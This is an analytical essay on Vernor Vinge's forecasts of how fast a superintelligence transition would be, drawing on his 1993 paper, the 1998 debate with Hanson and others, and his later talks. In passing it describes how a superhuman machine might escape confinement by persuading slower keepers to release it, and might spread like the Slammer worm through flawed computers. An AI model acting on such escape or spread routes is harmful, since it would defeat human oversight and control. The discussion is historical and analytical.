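# Vernor Vinge on the speed of the singularity: hard and soft takeoff

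## The 1993 essay and its picture of sudden change

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer. He argued that technology would soon produce minds greater than human ones, and he called that event the singularity. San Diego State University lists him as a professor emeritus of computer science who served from 1972 to 2000. He retired that year to write full-time, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. His novels *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End* won the Hugo Award, a leading prize in science fiction. An obituary in the science fiction trade magazine Locus, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), credits a 1993 paper with introducing the concept of the singularity, though he had been writing about it for a decade by then. Vinge's own *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*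 gives an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first on the subject in print.

For Vinge, the singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people can understand and predict progress much less well. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, but he said in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) that nothing has to become infinite at such a point. The same talk gives his best-known definitions of two ways the singularity might happen. A hard takeoff is a transition to superhuman intelligence that happens very quickly, perhaps in under 100 hours, and without obvious precursors. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree about when it began and ended.

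"Hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" describe how long the transition lasts once it has begun, not when it begins. Someone could expect a late hard takeoff, in which superhuman machines appear in 2150 and take over within a weekend, or an early soft one, which has already started and will last forty years.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium that March, is most definite about the date. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and his range is close to one from a workshop in August 1992, where he reports that most participants thought computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. The forecast does not cover whether the change would take a day or a decade. In the abstract, Vinge predicts that the means to create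 superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended," but he does not specify there how long "shortly" is.

### Why each mind would make the next one sooner

Vinge took the core of his argument from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and declined to guess what principles they would use. Alan Turing had said in 1951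 that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

Good described a loop but did not say how fast it would run. Vinge argued that it would run fast by comparing three ways of solving problems. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test each change on living bodies. Humans can model the world in their heads and test actions there, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines would run such mental tests much faster still. Progress would then speed up, including progress in making minds, so each new intelligence would produce the next "on a still-shorter time scale." Critics attacked this analogy in 1998.

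Vinge gives no figure for how much shorter each step would be, though the total time depends heavily on it. Suppose the first superhuman machine needs two years to design its successor, and each generation then takes half as long as the one before. The steps take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, and the total never exceeds four years, however many steps there are. If the first step takes two weeks instead, the total stays within four weeks. If the first step takes two years but each step is only a tenth shorter than the last, the total approaches twenty years. (In general, a first step of length *T*, with each step *r* times as long as the last, gives a total of *T*/(1 − *r*).) Progress accelerates in all three cases, but only the two-week case looks anything like a hard takeoff. So the argument, if it works, gives a reason to expect acceleration but no estimate of how long the process would take.

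Vinge had already described this kind of acceleration in his fiction. Stewart Brand summarised the stories collected as *Across Realtime* in *The Singularity* (1999): innovations that used to take years come in months, then in days, and then the record stops.

Vinge also thought that the loop would start soon after machines reached the human level. He wrote in 1993 that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can build more intelligent ones soon after. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, he called this step "only a small leap." He offered less argument for it than for the acceleration that would follow.

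### What he wrote about the speed of the event

The shortest time span that Vinge attaches to a definite scenario in the essay comes from the novelist Greg Bear, who, Vinge notes in a parenthesis, pictured the major changes happening "in a matter of hours." Vinge is referring to "Blood Music" (1983), a story about intelligent cells that remake the people they inhabit. He puts Bear's figure next to his own forecast, which suggests that he took it seriously, but he doesn't adopt it.

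Vinge is vaguer in his own voice and hedges nearly every time. He writes that "from the human point of view" the change will throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye." It will "probably" occur faster than any technical revolution so far, but earlier ones took decades or longer, so a transition of five years would fit that prediction. The triggering event will "likely" be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who cause it, and he imagines them protesting that all their previous models were catatonic and that they were only adjusting some parameters. This prediction concerns surprise rather than speed, since an unexpected event can still have slow consequences.

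Vinge comes closest to giving a duration when he asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two) after that?" He answers that he has only analogies, chiefly the rise of humankind, and that "we will be in the Post-Human era." On the natural reading, the decisive part of the transition takes two months at most. This is the best evidence that Vinge pictured a hard takeoff in 1993, before he used the term. But the two spans differ by a factor of about thirty, and he doesn't choose between them. Two days is well within the 100 hours of his later definition, while two months is more than 1,400 hours.

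In another passage, Vinge gives a much longer timescale. He writes that developments people had thought a million years away, if they were possible at all, will likely happen "in the next century." Whether he means the following hundred years or the twenty-first century, he allows decades for the largest consequences to arrive. The two passages are compatible if one distinguishes the loss of human control from what superhuman minds might do afterward. Vinge doesn't spell out that distinction, and quoting only one of the passages misrepresents his view.

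### Slow approach, abrupt arrival

Vinge still expected people to see symptoms of the singularity beforehand. He predicts that automation will take over increasingly high-level work until truly productive work belongs to a small and shrinking elite, and the old predictions of technological unemployment come true. Ideas will also spread faster. He says that when he began writing, a new idea took decades to reach the wider culture, but by 1993 the lag seemed more like eighteen months (though he admits that he might be losing his imagination with age). The idea of the singularity will itself become commonplace, yet when the singularity happens, "it may still be a great surprise."

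Vinge compares this combination to the shock wave that forms when a gas flow passes a critical speed. The speed can rise smoothly while the pressure still jumps across a very thin front. In this picture, years of visible acceleration are no evidence against a sudden break at the end, and they give little help in predicting when it will come. This does not quite fit the later definition of a hard takeoff, which has no obvious precursors. The 1993 version has many signs that a change is coming, though perhaps none that show it is imminent.

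Vinge's explanation of why the singularity had not happened yet also adds to the case for an abrupt arrival. He expected the software for a mind to be tricky to write, with "lots of false starts and experimentation", so that self-aware machines would appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If that is right, the first program that works will have more than enough computing power, and could run faster than a human mind from the start.

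He also named routes that look slower than a breakthrough in AI. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together, links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, and biology might improve the human brain. He called raising human intelligence through computers and networks intelligence amplification, or IA. He thought it was very likely much easier than pure AI, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. It was also well under way, and he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed modest computer science projects, including teams of humans and computers in chess tournaments, software for group work, and decision aids that take guidance from the user as well as giving it. He thought the Internet was moving fastest and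 "may run us into the Singularity before anything else."

These routes build up gradually, as in a soft takeoff, but Vinge thought they could also finish suddenly. If networked processors become common enough, he wrote, it may seem as if our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened. In a 1998 comment in *Singularity* on the same list of routes, he agreed that intelligence amplification (IA) might develop slowly, but added that it might be explosive once it happened. He would later recommend IA as a way for people to keep up with events, but in 1993 he did not find the safety he had hoped for in it, and concluded only that it might give people more options.

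### A mind a million times faster than its keepers

Vinge illustrates speed most concretely in an argument about confining superhuman machines. Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology theorist, had proposed that people could hold such machines behind rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with little access to outside data, by keepers who think a million times more slowly. He argues that over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release.

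A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keepers would have about 2,700 years of thought in one day of their time. It could plot for ten years in about five of their minutes. Vinge guesses that the mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks would be about 57,000 years to the mind.

These figures cover only thinking. The fast mind would experience a one-hour experiment as a wait of 114 years, and a chip factory's three-month production run as a wait of 250,000 years. If thinking takes up 90% of a ten-year project, and laboratory work, manufacture and waiting for computers take up the rest, then speeding up only the thinking a million times shortens the project to about one year, rather than five minutes. Faster thought could cut into the remaining year by picking better experiments or replacing them with simulations, as one would expect from the comparison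 with natural selection. But a simulation needs a correct model, and sometimes only an experiment can supply it. The constraint is probably weakest for software, where the experiments also run on computers, though they then compete for the hardware on which the mind itself runs.

In the 1993 essay, Vinge doesn't discuss what might slow a runaway once it has started. He comes closest when he imagines a future without a singularity, in which hardware stops improving because people fail to automate the complex work of designing it. But he treats that failure as a reason the runaway might never start. The omission isn't a fair objection to the prisoner example, which he uses to show that confinement fails, because a mind needs little besides time to think to persuade its way out. The example is much weaker support for the idea that the whole world would change in a day.

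Vinge thought raw speed mattered less than the kind of mind. He called a mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity" and one that is better in kind "strong superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. Good had reached a related conclusion from the engineering side. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he expected computers to gain roughly a million-fold advantage over the brain in pulse speed, but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would need to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once.

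Vinge admitted that strong superhumanity is hard to describe. He expected such minds to communicate at bandwidths far above speech or writing, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to grow or shrink to fit the problem. He believed that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak model, and that the strong one was the better guide to life after the singularity. A strongly superhuman mind might speed up the transition by needing fewer experiments than a merely faster mind, but increasing clock speed won't produce one unless a person or machine first works out how to build it.

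### The later versions

*Whole Earth Review* printed a shorter text, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), in its Winter 1993 issue. Vinge wrote notes on it ten years later, and a 2013 anthology reprinted the text and notes together under the same title (Vinge, 2013). The passages on speed compare as follows.

| Passage | Symposium paper, 1993 | Magazine text, 1993 | With the notes of 2003 |
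| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Present | Present | Present; "still" reasonable |
| "Perhaps in the blink of an eye" | "From the human point of view" | Without that qualifier | As in the magazine |
| "Blood Music" | "A matter of hours" | Absent | "A few hundred hours" |
| Faster than any earlier technical revolution | Present | Present | Present |
| "A month or two (or a day or two)" | Present | Present | Present |
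| Shock wave | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Internet may get there first | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Hard and soft takeoff | Absent | Absent | Defined |

The magazine version leaves out Bear's "matter of hours", but this probably doesn't mean that Vinge was backing away from the fastest scenario. Brand, the issue's guest editor, wrote in his introduction to Vinge's *Technological Singularity* that Vinge had revised the piece himself. However, other asides about science fiction were also cut, including a line on the ban on thinking machines in *Dune*, and the "blink of an eye" reads more strongly without its qualifier.

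In his 2003 notes, Vinge says the value of foresight and planning may depend on whether the takeoff is hard or soft. He again uses "Blood Music" as his example of a hard takeoff, but now says it takes "just a few hundred hours", or a couple of weeks, rather than the hours given in the 1993 paper. He considers a hard takeoff very difficult to plan for, and worst of all if it grows out of an arms race between two states. The notes also describe a soft takeoff, which is absent from the 1993 paper's passages on speed. It takes decades, "perhaps more than a century", and leaves time for planning and careful experiment.

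He also added what he now considered the strongest argument against any singularity, that people might never learn to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount, and a million-fold gain would add only twenty times that amount. Vinge was describing a world in which the runaway never happens. In the notes, he left open whether he expected a hard or soft takeoff if it did.

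## The 1998 exchange with critics over why the change should be fast

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson complained that people had held thousands of conversations about the singularity, but that most had wandered too widely to test the idea. He hoped to do better with a debate that he edited on a web page, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and thirteen did, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was writing about how to program an AI more capable than people. Good was invited but didn't comment. Vinge answered all thirteen. The argument continued from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, told the list that Vinge had warned that his university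 work might make his replies slow or brief.

Vinge began his replies by reducing his concept to two claims. The first was that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and the second was that such intelligence would make progress harder to understand. Neither claim is about speed, so someone could accept both and still expect the change to take a century.

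### More's case against a change within weeks

More disputed two assumptions he found in the 1993 essay: that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and that everything would then change "within hours or days or, at most, a few weeks." Vinge had allowed slightly longer in the essay, a month or two, but More's objections apply to two months just as well.

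More's comment later appeared with seven others in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2000), *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He granted that engineers could easily speed up a human-level AI. But he argued that the faster mind would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower minds, and would have only a human imagination. Humans already have human-level intelligence, he pointed out, and they haven't found a way to raise it. One AI might think much faster than one researcher, but a community of researchers can divide up the work. He thought that without better ideas about intelligence, extra speed would make no major difference, and enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

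More also doubted that a sudden superintelligence would change the world suddenly, because it would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their own pace. His example was computers, which businesses had used for decades before productivity gains began to show. Talking to the inventor Ray Kurzweil four years later, he dated those gains to the mid-1990s, when companies had reorganised around the technology (More and Kurzweil (2002), *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*). He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity."

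The computer example is strongest if superintelligences have to work through human companies and so meet the same delays, and much weaker if they can build and run their own factories. Vinge leaned toward the second possibility. He told the novelist Gregory Benford that superhuman beings would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure and not depend much on the people left behind. In his reply to Anders Sandberg, who had written about how technology spreads, he predicted "throw-away" infrastructure, so superior and easy to install that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. He didn't argue for either claim at length.

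More had allowed one exception: physical change could be quick if advanced nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence. In an argument posted to the list on 8 September, Bostrom supposed that people first develop nanotechnology that can build almost anything molecule by molecule, and use it to upload human minds (copy them into computers). Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain. On such hardware, each upload would experience more than two thousand years in a day. The uploads would also control a laboratory working at molecular speeds, so they wouldn't have to wait for people to carry out their experiments. Bostrom concluded that they could design better computers, build them and gather more raw materials in less than 24 hours.

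This answers More's point about experiments, but only by assuming that someone has already built the fast laboratory. The 24 hours start when the uploads start running, after work on nanotechnology and brain scanning that would probably take years and attract a lot of attention. Bostrom's scenario therefore easily meets the 100-hour limit in Vinge's later definition of a hard takeoff, but it has obvious precursors.

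### "Verticality" and Vinge's reason for expecting it

In his original comment, Bostrom had separated three things that people meant by "the singularity". He used "Verticality" for a point when technological development becomes extremely fast, "Superintelligence" for the creation of superhuman AI, and "Unpredictability" for a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Bostrom wrote that Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but that it wasn't clear which were part of his definition of the singularity. Someone can accept one of the three and reject another. For example, More thought superintelligence was possible but rejected Verticality, and Bostrom himself doubted Unpredictability.

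Vinge replied that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He based this on the evolutionary analogy from his 1993 essay, and now estimated that human thought allows adaptation several orders of magnitude faster than natural selection does. Computers were starting to run simulations faster than brains can, and Vinge thought it plausible that the resulting speedup would have "the appearance of 'Verticality' over the human phase." He didn't estimate how large this speedup would be.

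Addressing More's assumption about hours and weeks, Vinge referred back to this argument as his reason for expecting a "superfast" transition. A soft takeoff, he added, "would be ever so much safer, and I hope for one." He also took slow transitions seriously, and mentioned a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth and competition is ruthless everywhere else. He told Hanson that speculating about superhuman minds was fun, but that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death", presumably because people would then have time to act on their conclusions.

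Vinge said much less about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, and left More's doubts about it largely unanswered. He said that most people he had talked to found human-level AI harder to believe in than the step beyond it, and then discussed how even human-level AI might never arrive.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson's comment had challenged the idea of a self-improvement loop. He thought some people were picturing an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter, so that each round of work is shorter than the last. Suppose the first round takes a year. If the task never gets harder, infinitely many rounds fit into 101 years. But if each round is also 1% harder than the last, every round takes a full year, and intelligence grows by a steady 1% a year without exploding. If the difficulty rises faster than that, progress slows.

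Hanson argued that the task probably would get harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for decades without accelerating. Computer aids had made engineers more capable, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, hadn't sped up. He also argued that smarter or faster thinking lowers some production costs once, which raises world output once but doesn't make it keep growing faster. But a long series of such one-time gains would amount to faster growth. Whether the gains keep coming depends on how quickly the engineer's task gets harder.

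Hanson did not rule out explosive growth in general. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, June 1998) described a slow mode of economic growth, limited by people's unwillingness to wait for returns, and a fast mode, limited by the world's wealth. Past trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half.

After reading Vinge's replies, Hanson wrote on 7 September that timing was now the central issue. He said most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman AI and a barely imaginable world might come about if our descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge expected superhuman AI within decades, and then a transformation of the world within "a few years". This is far slower than the hours or weeks that More had attacked. It would count as a soft takeoff by Vinge's 2005 definitions, so Hanson's objections, if they succeed,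 count against a soft takeoff too. Hanson acknowledged that Vinge allowed for a slower transition, but wanted an argument for the fast one.

He read Vinge's analogy as a claim that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He saw two problems with this, assuming that economists' usual measures of progress, such as growth in world output, are valid. Progress had sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until a century ago, although brains ran no faster. Over the last century, computers had become vastly faster, but the rate of progress had not risen much.

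Vinge does talk about running simulations at higher speeds, but this reading leaves out half of the analogy. Humans overtook natural selection by testing ideas in their heads, not by having faster processors. A machine that modelled the world better than people do might bring a similar gain at the same clock speed, and Hanson's two objections don't address that possibility.

Hanson's point about the last hundred thousand years shows that progress can accelerate without faster brains, for example through language, farming and larger populations. It doesn't show that faster minds would have no effect. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, replied that, all else being equal, progress is "obviously" proportional to processor speed. He assumed that problem-solving is the main bottleneck, or that the tools for manipulating matter can keep up with thought, which More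 had questioned. Hanson's point still weakens the analogy as evidence, because if human progress sped up so much while brains stayed the same, history gives little reason to think that the speed of thought determines how fast progress goes.

The point about computers is weaker. Hal Finney, another member of the list, suggested that the world might not yet have enough computing power for it to matter. Yudkowsky answered that existing processors weren't intelligent, so making them faster made no difference. Yudkowsky seems right about what Vinge meant, because Vinge was writing about machines that drive progress themselves. But his answer also means that the history of computing up to 1998 could neither refute nor support Vinge's prediction.

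Hanson's most damaging remark, made in a parenthesis, was that even if progress does rise with processor speed, one would have to say how rapidly it rises. If processors were a million times faster than brains and progress rose in direct proportion to speed, a century of change would take about 53 minutes. If progress rose with the cube root of speed, it would be only a hundred times faster, and the same change would take a year. Vinge's analogy gives no way to choose between these. It still gives a reason to expect progress to accelerate once machines do the thinking behind it, but it falls well short of showing that the transition would be "superfast".

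Yudkowsky, who argued hardest for a fast transition, also rejected the analogy. On 17 September, in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson (1998) called him the only person there who seemed willing to defend explosive growth, and asked which analogies he would accept. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, accepted none, and said that analogies in favour of a singularity were as worthless as those against it. He expected an intelligence about five times the human level to move very quickly to nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. He wrote that the valid reasons for this were accessible only through technical knowledge, which left Hanson with little to examine. Yudkowsky was himself taking Drexler's word for the nanotechnology.

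### Vinge's three outcomes and his bets

On 16 September Hanson forwarded a message in which Vinge explained his expectations more fully. For planning purposes, Vinge distinguished three outcomes: no singularity (or none that anyone could recognise), a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He thought many mechanisms could lead to each. He then reviewed the routes in his 1993 essay, added two that had impressed him since, and ranked the outcomes he would bet on from most to least probable.

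| Route or outcome | Vinge's comment on its speed | Place in his ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-grained distributed systems | "Very hard takeoff" | First |
| No singularity, because people fail to manage software complexity | Does not apply | Second |
| Intelligence amplification (IA) | Perhaps slow to develop, perhaps explosive once it happened | Tied for third |
| Metaman | Probably very "gentle" | Tied for third |
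| AI | High possibility of a hard takeoff | Not named |
| Growth out of the Internet | None | Not named |
| Biological improvement | None | Not named |

Fine-grained distributed systems spread their computing over very large numbers of small, linked processors. Vinge doesn't explain in the message why this route should be the fastest. One likely reason is that the hardware would already be in place around the world, so a superhuman system could emerge without anyone building factories or installing machines first. That would also avoid some of the delays More described.

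Metaman is a scenario in which people and their networks gradually merge into a larger whole. Vinge credits it to "Greg Stockman", apparently meaning Gregory Stock, one of Hanson's invitees. Vinge recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference saying that this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

Vinge ranked the outcomes without giving probabilities, so although he thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely, he may well have put its chance below one half. He also called betting "really foolish now" and timed his odds to the second, at 10:58:51 on the morning of 15 September. Oddly, AI isn't in the first four places in his ranking, even though he saw a high possibility that it would lead to a hard takeoff. He may have meant to include it under the fifth, which he left as an ellipsis. The fast scenario he favoured was a network of small processors waking up, which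 he ranked above a single machine in a laboratory.

### Software that fails to keep up

Vinge had explained the second bet in his reply to More. He imagined an analyst in 2050 writing an essay on why it was obvious all along that superhuman machines would never arrive. The analyst's explanation is "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a half-joking law that software improves far more slowly than hardware, which is repeated in the 2003 notes. Vinge said he wasn't claiming the law was true. He called his own statement of it "a bungle" because it didn't define software effectiveness as a quantity.

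In this scenario every attempt to build a very large system fails. The Y2K problem, in which older programs were expected to misread the year 2000, becomes the first famous example of how hard it is to coordinate serious distributed computing. But Vinge's first bet depends on distributed computing going extremely well. His two leading outcomes therefore depend on much the same unsolved problem, which is how to organise huge numbers of processors. The takeoff could be very hard if people solve it, and there may be no singularity at all if they don't. He ranked the gradual Metaman route below both of these outcomes.

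Vinge suggested some signs that would help show whether a singularity was coming, though they reveal little about how long it would take once it began. He preferred to watch how people wrote programs rather than look for system failures, since some failures would happen even on the way to a singularity. If programmers kept to deterministic methods and went on calling the work "software engineering", he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological approaches for very powerful hardware, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years people might describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. He thought people would accept such unpredictability even where lives depended on it, as they had with working animals, and cited Lassie. Other signs of a coming singularity were lasting technological unemployment and an end to crippling shortages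 of scientists and engineers at leading research organisations.

### A hard takeoff in an arms race

Vinge's reply to Sandberg best explains his hope for a soft takeoff. He agreed with Sandberg that wars and other physical disasters would probably do little to stop technological progress, but he thought a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two states with military programs to create superintelligence, each convinced that whoever succeeds first wins for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race comes down to "final hours where very big chances are taken." He wrote that this might be a real extinction event. Much of the danger comes from the people involved, because both governments believe that a few hours could decide everything, and neither will risk stopping to check what it is about to switch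 on.

Later on 16 September, Hanson gave up on the focused debate he had wanted. In his answer to Vinge, which began "O.K. Uncle", he concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans. Hanson wrote that Vinge's opinions on how soon and how fast were no part of the concept, and that Vinge was "not willing to elaborate on or defend them." This is half fair. Vinge had just elaborated on them, giving speeds for several routes and a ranking, but he hadn't answered either of the 7 September objections in his message. Hanson kept working on the question himself. During the discussion he had drafted a paper that modelled economic history as a series of exponential growth modes. When he revised it in March 2000, he told the same mailing list, in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), that he was basically predicting a "singularity" in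 the next century.

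## Hard and soft takeoff in Vinge's talks and essay of 2005 to 2010

Vinge gave his fullest account of takeoff speed in September 2005 at Accelerating Change, a conference in Palo Alto whose themes that year were AI and intelligence amplification (IA). He said there that a hard takeoff takes perhaps under 100 hours and a soft one takes years, so a transition of two months, the longer span in his 1993 essay, would be neither. His definitions also varied. In his 2003 notes, a hard takeoff took a few hundred hours and a soft one took decades. In an April 2005 talk to USENIX, an association of people who build and run computer systems, a hard takeoff took only a few days or hours and a soft one took years (Vinge, 2005). The 100 hours therefore looks like an illustration rather than a derived threshold. He seems to have cared more about whether people would have time to plan and to get on good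 terms with the new minds than about the exact number.

In September he also cited two non-fiction books for the soft takeoff, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Moravec's *Robot*, along with Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. For the hard takeoff he cited only the short story "Blood Music". Even so, Vinge thought there were reasons to grant the hard takeoff "plausibility -- even likelihood". His notes for the talk don't list the reasons, though he gave two of them in 2008. The phrase doesn't mean that he thought a hard takeoff more likely than a soft one. It fits his bets of 1998, when he ranked a very hard takeoff first but gave no probabilities.

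Vinge saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff and referred his audience to Kurzweil and Moravec for them. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which would begin so abruptly that it would resemble a natural disaster more than a social or technological change. Any warning signs would be like those before an avalanche or an earthquake.

The earthquake comparison helps explain what Vinge meant by "without obvious precursors". Geologists know which faults are dangerous, and strain can build up along a fault for a century, but nobody can predict the week when it will slip. Similarly, people might expect superhuman machines for decades and still not know that a particular experiment would produce one. On this reading, the 2005 definition is compatible with the years of general warning in the 1993 essay. People can prepare for earthquakes because they know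 what an earthquake does to a building, but Vinge thought a hard takeoff was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. In his 2003 notes, he had written that even someone able to nudge an avalanche as it starts may not know which nudge is right.

He sketched three ways it might happen: as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing success (perhaps an accidental one), or as the climax of an arms race. Only the arms race, which he had described in 1998, involves anyone trying to get ahead by force.

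Vinge didn't think a soft takeoff would make the world afterward any easier to understand. The technology writer Jon Udell, who attended the talk, recalled Vinge's explanation in *Accelerating Change 2005* (Udell, 2005). Someone could bring Mark Twain up to date on the modern world in an afternoon, and Twain would enjoy it, but nobody could explain any of it to a goldfish. After either kind of takeoff, the people left behind would be in the goldfish's position. The extra years of a soft takeoff matter because people can use them to influence what gets built, or to change themselves. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge said that his claim that the world would be unintelligible might be moot if people became smarter on the way. He remembered Moravec objecting to the word "singularity" in 1982 for this reason. Moravec intended to "ride that curve"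 and expected to understand what was happening throughout.

### Helping people keep up

In 2005, under the heading "Trying for a soft takeoff", Vinge proposed working on IA. He thought banning research was futile. He told Orban that suppression usually leaves a technology with elites or the military, and leaves the planning to self-appointed experts who are often "self-selected for incompetence." IA needed no ban or new programme, since thousands of researchers were already working on it, many without thinking about the singularity. It might let researchers keep up as events moved toward a runaway, and with the Internet it might let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and give advice.

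But Vinge conceded that this "might not slow the transition". If so, the result would still be a hard takeoff by his own definition, though the people watching it would be better equipped. For 100 hours to give people as much thinking time as a year does now, they would have to think about 88 times faster. The tools that Vinge had in mind for the near future wouldn't do that. In 2008 he described a head-up display that combined Internet search with mathematical and modelling software, which would make its wearer better informed and perhaps give them a kind of artificial intuition. That could help a great deal over five years, but it probably wouldn't make much difference over 100 hours, so the remedy works best if the takeoff is already fairly slow.

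IA is also one of the routes to the singularity, so promoting it could bring about the event it is supposed to help people manage. In notes for a talk at a conference on applications of AI, Vinge (2010) tied the safety of IA to its speed. He wrote that extreme IA wouldn't be especially safe if it arrived abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it could also proceed gradually.

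Vinge got a version of this worry from his friend Mike Gannis, whose objection he paraphrased in the 2005 talk. Gannis argued that humans carry millions of years of "bloody baggage" from evolution, which may now be unnecessary and even suicidal, while machines that people design from scratch needn't inherit any of it. If humans were going to turn themselves into gods, Gannis said, he would trust only himself to go first.

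Vinge called this a valid objection, except for the last sentence. He had made much the same point in 1993, when he wrote that IA for individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". In 2005 he answered that nobody could ban secret military work on IA, so governments and researchers should encourage public work, and as many people as possible should benefit from it. He argued that humanity as a whole was already a greater source of wisdom than any one person, and that technology could draw on that wisdom step by step.

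This deals with only half of Gannis's objection. It makes one amplified person or army less likely to get far ahead of everybody else, but every amplified person would still have the violent inheritance, so it relies on large numbers of them to restrain one another. Giving IA to millions of people also takes time, which a hard takeoff wouldn't allow. Vinge trusted people more than Gannis did. He told Orban that almost all of the hundreds of millions of people then online were "persons of goodwill", and in a later interview with Marshall, in *Time Will Tell*, he said that humans had a lot of potential for moral improvement.

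### One experiment that works

Vinge returned to the subject in "Signs of the Singularity", an essay in the June 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He described five scenarios and expected some combination of them. Four were the routes he had listed in 1993: AI, IA, biological improvement of the brain, and the Internet together with its users. The fifth was Digital Gaia, in which the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects becomes a superhuman being. The 1993 essay had mentioned this idea only in passing.

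In the essay, Vinge imagines a hard takeoff that starts with a research group exploring the range of settings its general theory allows. One experiment "finally gets things right", and the result transforms the world in hours. The group resembles the researchers he described in 1993, who protest that they were only adjusting parameters, but this group is looking for what it finds.

Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* overstates this passage by reporting that Vinge thought the singularity would probably be a hard takeoff. In the lines it quotes, he writes that a hard takeoff would probably come from intentional research, not that one would probably happen. When he gives his grounds, he writes of the "possibility" of a hard takeoff. He had been even more cautious in March, when he told Orban that he wasn't saying things would go that way, only that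 a hard takeoff was imaginable. He added that it scared him and that most of his friends who discussed the singularity thought it terribly unlikely. "Imaginable" is weaker than the "likelihood" of 2005, but he was speaking off the cuff, so the difference is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

### The Slammer worm

One of his two reasons was Slammer, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) that spread across the Internet in January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. Vinge recalled to Orban that Slammer had saturated the machines it could reach within about 20 minutes of its release. A worm can spread this fast because every infected machine starts infecting others. If the number of infected machines doubles every minute, one machine becomes about a million in 20 minutes, and growth slows only when few targets are left. Vinge suggested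 that a superhuman intelligence running on such a network might bootstrap itself in an afternoon instead of over decades.

Slammer does support one step in this argument. A superhuman program that had already been written could spread to ordinary computers before anyone organised a response, provided that it didn't need rare or specialised hardware and that enough of those computers had a flaw it could use.

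The worm is not evidence for the other step, in which the program quickly becomes more capable, because Slammer's last copy was the same program as its first. To produce a hard takeoff, a program would have to use the extra machines to think better, and how well it could do so depends on its software. If software lagged as far behind hardware as in Murphy's Counterpoint, a program that spread to a million machines would gain little from them. A program whose copies could divide a research problem among themselves might gain far more.

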